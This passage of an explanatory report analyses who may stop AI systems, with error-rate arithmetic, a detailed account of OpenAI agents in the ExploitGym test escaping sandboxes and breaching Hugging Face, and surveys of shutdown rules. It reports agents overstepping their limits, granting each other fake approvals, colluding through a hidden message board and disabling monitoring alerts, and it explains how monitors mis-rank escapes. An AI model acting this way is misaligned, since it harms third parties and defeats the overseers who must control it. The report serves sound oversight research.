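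*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines the same trade-off in how organisations choose projects. It compares a polyarchy, in which any of several managers can accept a project, with a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at each level. A polyarchy accepts more bad projects, while a hierarchy rejects more good ones. For shutdowns, a polyarchy corresponds to the either-may-stop rule and a hierarchy to dual approval, and neither is better in general.

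In a later article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best size for a committee and how many of its members should have to agree. They also counted the cost of evaluating each project, including members' time. For an investment committee, that cost is mostly salaries, but an AI system may be doing damage while the approvers decide whether to shut it down.

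### What the wait costs

Waiting for a second person adds to the damage only when the emergency is real. When a missed stop costs £100,000 and a false stop £50,000, dual approval without any delay cost £2,013 per alarm, compared with £3,250 for approval by one person. The examples below add a ten-minute delay in reaching the second person and cover two kinds of harm.

In the slow case, an agent is putting errors into supplier records. Each minute adds £100 of damage, so the damage would take nearly 17 hours to reach £100,000. In the fast case, an agent is sending customer data to an outside server. Each minute adds £5,000, so the damage reaches the full £100,000 in 20 minutes.

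Under dual approval, the two engineers stop the agent in 81 out of 100 real emergencies, since each recognises 90% of them. In those 81 cases, the company also pays for the damage done during the ten-minute wait. The table already includes the full cost of the 19 missed stops. One alarm in ten is real, so the wait adds an average of £81 per alarm in the slow case and £4,050 in the fast one.

| Rule | No wait | Slow harm, ten-minute wait | Fast harm, ten-minute wait |
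|---|---|---|---|
| One person | £3,250 | £3,250 | £3,250 |
| Dual approval | £2,013 | £2,094 | £6,063 |
| Two-of-three quorum | £606 | £703 | £5,466 |

A second opinion is still worth having when harm is slow, but when harm is fast, letting one person act alone is the cheapest of the four rules. Dual approval then costs nearly twice as much, and even the quorum costs more than one person deciding. An either-may-stop rule needs no wait if both engineers are already watching, but it still costs £4,488 because of its false stops.

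The break-even ratio rises with the damage done during the wait. If *D* is that damage as a fraction of the harm from a missed stop, dual approval is worthwhile only when a false stop does more than about 0.21 + 1.9*D* times as much harm as a missed stop. In the slow case, *D* is 0.01 and the ratio rises only slightly, to 0.23. In the fast case, *D* is 0.5 and the ratio is about 1.16, so a false stop would have to do more harm than missing the emergency altogether.

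By this calculation, if a false stop costs £50,000, dual approval is worth having as long as the second person answers within about two and a half hours in the slow case, or about three minutes in the fast case. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline would allow at most £3,000 of damage in the slow case but the full £100,000 in the fast one.

An engineer who has just been woken may not know whether the harm is fast or slow. The choice then depends on the average cost across both cases, and fast emergencies account for most of it. If 30% of real emergencies are fast and the rest are slow, dual approval costs about £3,284 per alarm, slightly more than letting her decide alone. A ten-minute wait can therefore be a bad idea even when most emergencies are slow.

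### When many people can stop the system

Letting either of two people stop the agent roughly doubles the number of false stops, and adding more people increases it further. If any of ten engineers can stop the agent, and each wrongly stops it in 5% of harmless alarms, the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a general version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several people all want what is best for everyone, and that each can take a step that affects the others. If each acts on her own judgement, however careful, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

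Among ten engineers looking at the same ambiguous logs, the one who presses the shutdown button will probably be the one who finds them most alarming. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect in auctions, where the winning bidder is the person who valued the item most and so may well have paid too much.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. People who acted without general consent, such as whistleblowers, have sometimes done a great deal of good.

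How much the curse matters for shutdowns depends on how harmful a false stop is. In the example, increasing the number of people who can stop the agent from two to ten prevents about one missed stop per 1,000 alarms and adds about 273 false stops. That is worthwhile only if a false stop does less than about 0.4% as much harm as a missed one. This is probably true in a factory with a stop button on every machine, where a missed stop could crush a worker's hand, but probably not at a company whose model serves thousands of customers, at least if the whole model would be shut down.

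Requiring all ten engineers to approve a stop would not solve the problem. If each independently recognised 90% of emergencies, the group would fail to stop the system in 65% of them. The least worried engineer would decide, so the curse would apply to keeping the system running instead of stopping it.

In theory, a quorum in between does much better. If a shutdown requires any three of the ten to agree, the chance of a false stop is about 1%, and the chance of a missed stop is less than one in a million. Swain and Guttmann were right to advise scepticism about error rates that low, because ten engineers who rely on the same faulty monitor can all miss the same emergency.

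### Where the calculation breaks down

The largest gap in this analysis is the values of *f* and *m*, which a company can only guess without a record of how often on-call staff misjudge alarms about AI agents. If *f* were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the break-even ratio before delay would fall from 0.21 to about 0.06. If *f* were 0.01, it would rise to about 1. Realistic drills could improve these estimates, but a company would need about 140 drills with staged emergencies to estimate a 10% rate of missed stops to within five percentage points either way.

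Alarms also differ in how hard they are to judge, which a single pair of error rates does not capture. An agent deleting a database is easy to recognise as dangerous, whereas one that has logged in to an unfamiliar server may be harmless. If nearly everyone misjudges the hard cases and nobody misjudges the easy ones, two people will tend to make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other, so a second opinion is least useful in the hard cases, where the first person most wants one.

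The rule can also change *f* and *m*, for example through social loafing. Suppose two engineers with an either-may-stop rule each leave some of the watching to the other, so that *m* rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Together they now miss 4% of emergencies instead of 1%. That is still better than the 10% missed by one attentive person, and the pair would keep their advantage until *m* reached about 0.32. With the same lapse in attention, a pair under dual approval would miss 36% of emergencies.

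Sharing the decision might also make people readier to propose a stop, because they know a colleague must confirm it. Suppose that one engineer's rate of missed stops falls from 0.10 to 0.05 as a result, while her rate of false stops rises from 0.05 to 0.20. If her colleague judges as before, dual approval makes false stops 1% of the time and misses 14.5% of emergencies, down from 19% in the original table. One person acting alone would still miss fewer. The improvement also depends on the colleague judging for himself, and he may be less careful if she calls him about every alarm.

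The formulas also don't account for someone who deliberately makes the wrong decision. After a malicious false stop, the company can usually find out who pressed the button and restart the system, but a colleague who keeps refusing to approve a stop may be hard to tell from one who is honestly unsure.

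## What happened when staff had to decide whether to stop AI agents?

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide several times whether to stop agents that were getting out of a test environment. After one alarm they left the test running. After a second they interrupted it, then restarted it two days later. By the time a third alarm led them to halt it, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, with many of the events timed to the minute. The report is a company's account of its own failures and contains little about what individual employees knew. Even so, its timings show that requiring a second signature would have added only minutes to a response that was delayed for days by other causes.

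### What the agents were doing

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, in isolated virtual computers known as sandboxes. The agents could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory but weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use Artifactory to leave each other notes and to reach the internet.

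An internal team noticed an agent doing both in late May. According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report, the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or what it meant.

### 27 June: staff leave the test running

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, and they kept using it for another week.

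Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff made this decision themselves. OpenAI used the word "advised", which leaves open whether someone else had the final say. OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part, whether they knew about the administrator access, or why they thought it was safe to continue. An online review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticises the technical report for containing essentially no reasoning from employees.

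Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on six days they spent at OpenAI, studying the agents for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Their agreement with the company did not allow them to assess how well it responded.

The responders correctly traced the alarm to ExploitGym but saw no need to act. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone wanted to stop the test and couldn't get a colleague to agree. This is only a guess, but because hacking looks normal in a hacking test, staff may have treated ExploitGym as the explanation and stopped asking whether the agents had gone beyond the test.

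Dual approval would have made no difference here, because nobody seems to have proposed a stop. A rule letting either of two responders order a stop alone would have helped only if one of them was uneasy. The people best placed to object were on the team that had seen an agent reach the internet in May. A second opinion from that team might have changed the outcome, but one from another on-call engineer looking at the same alert probably wouldn't have.

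### 5 to 7 July: a stop and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the compromised installation offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI also paused a number of evaluations, according to Wijk and colleagues. The responders evidently had the authority to shut down a shared service within hours, and OpenAI does not mention any wait for approval.

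OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. It had closed the weakness that gave the agents administrator access, but the leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board that the 27 June responders had identified. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by the end of that day they had a new message board.

The mistake resembles the one at the Salem nuclear station, where staff restarted the reactor without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed. A second approver could have helped more with the AI restart than with any of the stops, but only if they had read the findings from May and June. Another manager with the same briefing would probably have approved the restart too.

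Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company's systems had flagged the activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations "were allowed to continue" both times. That is accurate for 27 June, but after 5 July OpenAI interrupted the tests and then restarted them too soon. A rule that made stopping easier wouldn't have prevented the early restart.

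### 11 to 13 July: nobody knows there is anything to stop

An agent first ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Somebody at OpenAI could presumably have halted the test at any point in those hours, but nobody there knew about the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. Hugging Face knew about the attack and locked the intruders out of its own systems on 13 July, but it had no control over the computers they were running on. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

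A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before Hugging Face acted. This was the biggest interruption to the attack, and it may have been an accident. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process unexpectedly killed the runs.

The agents also had a crude system for approving each other's actions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had permission. An approval is invalid if the approver has no authority to give it, and a short deadline leaves little time to notice the problem.

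### 19 to 29 July: ten days to stop everything

The next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders had to work out that ExploitGym agents were responsible. They began stopping the test at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of a server and created a new administrator account.

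OpenAI connected this activity with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, after finding that both companies were tracing the same stolen credentials, and then had to stop much more than one test.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory |
| By 23 July | All workloads using the family of research models involved, according to reports it received; it also locked their weights |
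| 25 July | All training and inference for the main model responsible and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | A further, little-used copy from the same family |

The reports of 23 July were incomplete. OpenAI doesn't explain why it stopped training and inference two days after it had supposedly shut the workloads down. By then the company's leadership was closely involved, and there is no sign that anyone resisted, so a lack of authority is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. OpenAI seems to have lacked a full list of what was running and where. It is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task, which suggests that responders in July had no such tool.

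After the shutdown, a second engineer could have searched for surviving copies of the agents without relying on the list the first had used to shut them down. This check would not have delayed the shutdown.

### How long would a second signature have taken?

If OpenAI had required a second signature for each stop, and reaching the second person had taken ten minutes, as in the earlier example, the added delay would have been far shorter than the delays that actually occurred.

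| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Wait for a second signature (assumed) | 10 minutes |
| From the 19 July alert to the first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the first command on Hugging Face's servers to the 19 July alert | 7 days 20 hours |
| From the 27 June alert to taking Artifactory offline | 8 days |
| From the first stops to shutting down the last known copy | 10 days |

On 19 July, the extra signature would have lengthened the response by about 3%. Staff took most of the response time to notice the danger, understand it and find everything that had to stop.

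A ten-minute wait can still be harmful. On 26 June the agents created a new administrator account 13 minutes after getting administrator access, and a second one nine minutes after that. If OpenAI had noticed the access immediately, a ten-minute wait would have used about three-quarters of the time available to prevent both accounts. The delay from a second signature therefore matters relatively more as detection improves.

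### The 30-minute rule

Under the plan of action at the end of OpenAI's technical report, the most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

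According to OpenAI's blog post, the 30 minutes start when staff receive the page. The company separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. An agent could therefore run for an hour after the monitor detected a problem without anyone missing a target.

Under OpenAI's wording, people have to pause the work when problems are unresolved, although CyberScoop wrote that such problems would "automatically pause the work". If those people don't answer the page, the rule alone doesn't stop the work. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond within a short time.

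The rule also doesn't cover disagreement among the three teams. On a strict reading, teams that disagree have not conclusively determined anything, so they should pause. Any team with doubts could then force a pause, much as under an either-may-stop rule. A research manager who thinks the matter is settled might read the rule differently. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

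### How the deadline differs from dual approval

When staff are unsure or absent, the system keeps running under dual approval but stops under a default-to-stop deadline. Dual approval requires those who want to stop the system to make the case for it, whereas the deadline requires those who want to keep it running to do so.

| After a page | Dual approval | Default-to-stop deadline |
|---|---|---|
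| One person sees a danger but can't reach the other | The agents keep running | The first person can pause them at once |
| Both people are unsure | The agents keep running | Staff pause them after 30 minutes |
| Staff wrongly decide that the alarm is false | The agents keep running | The agents keep running |
| Nobody answers | The agents keep running | The agents keep running, unless the pause is automatic |

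A deadline thus protects against hesitation but not against confident mistakes. The decision of 27 June could have been either. The agents really were using Artifactory in ways nobody had intended, so the alarm was not false, and the new rule, read literally, would have required a pause. But responders who thought "it's only the hacking test" could well have recorded the same alarm as a false positive. To prevent this, the rule would have to count an alarm as false only if the agent stayed within its permitted limits, even when responders know which test set it off.

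On 19 July the deadline would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Staff would still have had to know what to pause. The alert pointed to some accounts, but OpenAI connected them with ExploitGym only later. A default-to-stop rule therefore has to specify how widely to pause when responders can't identify the source in time. For example, it could require them to pause every test that can reach the affected service.

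### What the deadline costs in false stops

Staff who pause agents whenever they are in doubt will pause a lot of harmless work. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, of which 100 were real, dual approval led to about 2 false stops and 19 missed emergencies. Suppose instead that staff work under a 30-minute deadline, clear 80% of the harmless alarms in time, and wrongly clear 5% of the real ones. They would then make 180 false stops and miss 5 emergencies.

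Compared with dual approval, the deadline prevents 14 missed emergencies and adds about 178 false stops. The deadline is worthwhile if a false stop does less than about 8% as much harm as a missed emergency, leaving aside the damage done while staff investigate. These rates are invented, and a company would have to calculate its own from its alarm records.

Faster investigation would make the rule much less harmful. If staff could clear 95% of harmless alarms within the 30 minutes, they would make only 45 false stops, and the deadline would be worthwhile even if each false stop did nearly a third as much harm as a missed emergency. Good logs and a clear record of what each agent may do could therefore prevent more harm than debating the number of approvers.

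A company could also reduce false stops by giving staff more time to check alarms, but real emergencies would then last longer. Suppose 180 harmless alarms and 20 real ones are still unresolved after 30 minutes, and another 30 minutes would let staff clear 90 of the harmless ones. If a false stop costs £1,000, the extra time would save £90,000. But the 20 real emergencies would also continue for those 30 minutes, costing £60,000 if each does £100 of damage a minute, or £600,000 if each does £1,000. The longer deadline would therefore save money overall only at the lower rate of damage.

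The decision to stop an AI system depends largely on how easily work can resume. OpenAI describes another monitor, for long-running sessions, that can pause a session before alerting the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. A false stop may delay one person by a few minutes. Pausing the training of a leading model is more disruptive. OpenAI says that its broader pause after the incident, along with the related security work, came at significant cost and delayed its research. Staff who expect to answer for such a delay may be tempted to declare an alarm false just before the thirty-minute deadline.

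OpenAI tries to filter out false alarms before they reach staff. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a quick first screen that accepts some false alarms so that it misses less. An AI reviewer then checks what the screen flags, and an investigating agent examines the remaining cases in detail. Training runs for the most advanced models, and OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool Codex, skip the first screen and go straight to the AI reviewer. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model output it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

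If an alarm must pass several filters before anyone sees it, any one of them can block a real alarm, which is the same drawback that dual approval has.

OpenAI tested its newer monitoring by replaying the July incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had studied this incident while improving its monitors, so an unfamiliar kind of escape would be a harder test. The replay also didn't test how staff would respond to the alert, and in the real incident they had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

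### September: a quick alarm and a slow stop

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report.

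If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by more than an hour and a half. It may not have applied, because the rule covers only the most severe alerts. This also means that a serious alert can escape the deadline if it is rated too low. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other escapes of this kind that its monitors had rated too low. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it hadn't got out, although it had contacted outside services.

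Here too, the published accounts don't mention anyone waiting for a second approval. Because of the delay, OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening. It also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

### Towards automatic shutdown

OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, and it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building one (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026).

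In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which blocks all the job's further requests for model output. The job stops within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. Any research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.

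Control Room moves OpenAI closer to automatic shutdown because the monitor can send the shutdown order itself. If every copy of a model has to ask for permission, Control Room should also make it harder to overlook a little-used copy, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July. OpenAI is not known to have replaced the 30-minute deadline, which still matters when a monitor raises an alarm but leaves the decision to staff.

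Automatic shutdown can also stop jobs by mistake. If Control Room fails, it blocks every job that depends on it, so one fault could halt research across the company. OpenAI accepts this risk to avoid the opposite failure, in which agents keep running while the safeguard is down. Agents did weaken OpenAI's monitoring twice in October, once by switching off automatic alerts to staff, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

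When people make the decision, they now account for much more of the delay than the machine does. If reaching a colleague took ten minutes, that would be about 17 times as long as Control Room takes to stop the job.

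## Where are two-person rules already used or proposed for AI?

Companies and lawmakers have written several two-person rules for AI, mostly for accessing a model or acting on its output. OpenAI's on-call staff are allowed to end an experiment without a second person's approval. Proposals for shutdown seldom specify how many people should decide, and the most detailed one lets a single worried employee start a pause.

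### Access to model weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a second person's authorisation whenever an employee needs access to the weights of a model under its stricter security standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets the authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

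A thief who copies the weights can run the model on his own computers, where Anthropic cannot monitor it or shut it down. As with a bank payment, holding up a legitimate request usually does no harm beyond the delay.

The rule mainly protects against stolen accounts. A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password would still need the security key and approval from a second employee. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* argued for this design in 2023, noting that major technology companies already used it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also presents it as established good practice.

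*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical online post, quotes the company's policy on insider risk. Under that policy, any insider who could request temporary access to systems that process the model weights counted as a "sophisticated" risk and fell outside the scope of the security standard. Anthropic therefore did not promise that its protections would stop such insiders from stealing the weights, although requiring a second approver would still make theft harder.

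The approver also reads the employee's reason before deciding, so the approval is closer to the nurses' primed check than to an independent one. If most requests are routine, the approver may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic gives no figures for how often approvers refuse.

Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. One careless change there could disable a safeguard. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, but a model's review can't replace a person's approval under a two-person rule.

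### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

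Suppose a football club uses such a system to spot banned supporters, and it flags a man at the turnstile. Two stewards must each compare his face with the photograph and confirm that it is the same man before the club can turn him away because of the system's result.

The rule is justified by the serious consequences of a wrong match, according to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Article 14(5) does not forbid the second steward from hearing the first one's verdict, although the word "separately" suggests an independent check. If the man closely resembles the banned supporter, both stewards may make the same mistake however carefully they look.

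The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception can cover cases in which a wrong match leads to an arrest or a refusal at the border. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, police who identify people in public in real time need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, normally beforehand, but may start without it if the case is too urgent to get it first.

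The two-person requirement is law but will not apply until 2 December 2027, the start date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives for the category that includes remote biometric identification.

The same article has a different rule for stopping a system. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This provision does not mention a second person, and its plural "natural persons" only describes whoever is assigned to oversight.

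The provision also doesn't clearly give one person the right to stop the system alone. It requires that overseers have the means to stop the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't say whether an employer may make them get permission first. A company that required a manager's signature could argue that its overseers still had those means. But the article also requires effective oversight, which the company would find hard to claim if the system went on doing harm while the overseer looked for the manager.

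### The American security catalogue

The US standards agency NIST has a general two-person rule for computer systems, which organisations can also apply to AI. The rule, called "dual authorization", is safeguard AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. An organisation lists the commands or other actions it wants to protect, and each needs approval from two authorised people.

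This safeguard is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. According to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, the catalogue suggests rotating the approvers so that two people have less opportunity to collude. With rotation, though, the approvers on duty in an emergency may know little about the system. The catalogue also links the safeguard to its sections on backups and wiping storage media, where one wrong command could destroy data permanently.

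NIST's advice on emergencies has become less firm. The previous edition, reproduced by the security company Tenable, stated that organisations "do not require" dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A US government security guide on STIG Viewer (2013) explains that getting the second approval may take too long. In the current edition, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST only asks organisations to consider the risk of using dual authorisation "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety".

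The newer wording suits systems that are dangerous to switch off, such as ambulance dispatch, where responding immediately to a fault might be a mistake. But it also lets a company require two people for an urgent shutdown, as long as it has considered the risk. Both editions mention only public and environmental safety. Dual approval was much too slow in the earlier example of an agent sending customer data to an outside server, but a company might not see that as a public safety issue.

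### A committee with its hand on the switch

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) discuss a powerful AI system that serves several stakeholders, such as companies or governments, under a shared committee. They suggest that a shutdown command might need full consensus for some systems, while for others any stakeholder might have the authority to order a shutdown alone. They do not specify which systems should have which rule.

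Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger suggest giving each member of a diverse committee the power to start a shutdown, to restrain risk-taking. Suppose two governments share a system, and one is willing to endanger people worldwide for a political goal. If either government can stop the system, the more cautious one can prevent this alone, whereas under a consensus rule it would need the other's agreement.

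Critch and Krueger also describe a danger that the people running a reactor or an airliner don't face. A committee member may suspect that the AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators did not intend. If she proposes a shutdown and the others refuse, the system might learn of the proposal and make a later shutdown harder, so she may keep her suspicion to herself. Critch and Krueger therefore want committees to be able to deliberate in private, but a member who can shut the system down alone doesn't need to give any warning.

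If each member can shut the system down alone, members who disagree about whether it is working properly might stop it so often that nobody wants to share it. If society depends on the system, a malicious member or a hacker who took over one member's controls could threaten to shut it down. Critch and Krueger would therefore give this power only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable. They also see the danger as an argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

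The simplest form of shared control they mention is a computer system that runs only after several users enter their passwords. The users share control only over starting the system, unless it regularly asks for all the passwords again. In that case, any one user can stop it by declining to enter theirs.

### Corrections prepared in advance

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that AI companies prepare a range of responses for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. The mildest include blocking one user or limiting prompts per hour. Stronger ones remove a capability or forbid certain uses, and the strongest shut the model down. A company can also keep a list of essential customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. A narrow restriction harms fewer customers, which should make staff less reluctant to use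 it early.

O'Brien and colleagues want each company's response plan to define who has authority to order these corrections, and the chain of command when the top decision-makers are unavailable. They do not recommend how to divide the authority, but they ask companies to consider sharing it, and cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

They also describe pauses in COVID-19 vaccine trials. After a participant fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial without the other's agreement. Restarting took much longer and required more approval. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

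The three invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections* suggest who might decide in practice. In two, security staff take the problem to the company's chief information security officer and call an emergency meeting before they restrict or withdraw the model. In the third, one person orders the shutdown.

That scenario begins at one in the morning. A user has asked a model to develop an antiviral drug, and one copy of the model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, who continue to get strange answers. By five, the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the requests. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults the response plan and orders an emergency shutdown "without further authorization" because of the risk, the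 scale of the problem and its unknown cause.

The automatic limit would probably have been slow to trigger. It triggers when 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the faulty ones. If the limit counts all responses, about 30% would have to be faulty before it triggered, which takes nearly two hours in this scenario. The team leader's decision is also less bold than it looks, because only essential users still had access by then, although a false stop could hurt those customers most. Cutting off a hospital at five in the morning might justify calling the sleeping security chief, if the hospital was already on a backup or someone could switch it over while waiting for an answer.

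### Recent proposals

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 specify how many people must approve an emergency shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) focuses on technical measures, such as locating rogue systems and preventing them from spreading. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists off-switches as a research topic, partly because when a system is switched off, another may have to take over a critical task such as driving.

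*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses how people authorise dangerous actions and treats the independence of checks as more important than their number. Two checks that rely on the same data or mistaken assumption may fail together. The paper recommends stronger authorisation with fewer shared weaknesses as the possible consequences grow, while allowing for urgency and the harm that delay could cause.

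*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Under the proposal, more people would have a say as a pause gets longer.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Halt a training run at once | Any worried member of staff, however junior, or the president |
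| Keep it halted for more than about an hour | More senior staff, after a written justification to the compliance and risk teams |
| Keep it halted for several more hours | The project's board and a senior government official become involved |
| Resume training, or extend the pause further | The board, which must see a safety case before training resumes |
| Move a model to its next stage of development | A supermajority of the board |

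To halt the model, the employee instructs a designated contact, who carries out the order. This takes two people, but it is not dual approval because the contact has no veto. He works under a rota of senior staff and stays away from the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk him out of stopping it. Even the president's order has to go through him, so the project would need a deputy for when he can't be reached.

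Hastings-Woodhouse considers the objection that an employee might sabotage the project by pretending to be worried about safety. Staff could instead request a pause, which a compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly people could lose control of an AI system, and Hastings-Woodhouse can't rule out hours or even minutes. The more cautious choice is to let anyone stop the training run but require senior approval for a longer pause. A saboteur acting alone could then delay the project by only about an hour at a time, although several false alarms in a row would delay it longer.

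The proposal doesn't make clear what happens if a pause needs senior approval to last longer than an hour and nobody senior answers. The pause might seem to lapse, but training may not resume until the board has seen a safety case. The safety case requirement should take priority, because otherwise a dangerous run could restart just because a manager was absent.

The supermajority vote lets a minority of the board keep a model from advancing. On a board of nine with a two-thirds threshold, for example, four members could block the next stage. The proposal therefore makes stopping easier than continuing, much as nuclear power stations do.

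### Could an access rule slow down a shutdown?

None of the adopted rules described above expressly requires two people to stop an AI system, but two of the rules could have that effect by accident.

Under the design that Anthropic proposed in 2023, nobody has permanent access to "production-critical environments", and employees must ask a colleague for temporary access. If a company follows this design and its on-call engineer can stop a misbehaving agent only by logging in to such an environment, she needs a colleague's approval to shut the agent down, even if the company never intended to require it. The company could avoid this by giving her a separate control that stops agents but doesn't let her read or copy the weights.

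The NIST safeguard carries a similar risk because each organisation chooses which privileged commands it covers. These are commands that ordinary users can't give, and they usually include stopping a server. A company that required dual authorisation for every privileged command would therefore need two people for a shutdown. It should list individually the commands that need two people and leave out those that only stop something.

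Requiring a second approval before permanently deleting a model is worth the delay, provided that one person can first stop the model from running. O'Brien and colleagues count both deletion and switching off the power as forms of shutdown, but deleting the last copy of the weights can't be reversed, unlike switching off the power. Deletion would also destroy evidence of what went wrong.

US law mostly leaves open who may stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and disclosure instead of giving anyone the power to interrupt a system. In most cases the company decides. If it has no rule like OpenAI's, an engineer who sees a dangerous agent must guess whether she may stop it. She may well call a colleague first to be safe, which delays the shutdown as a formal second signature would.

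## Who could order an AI company to shut a model down?

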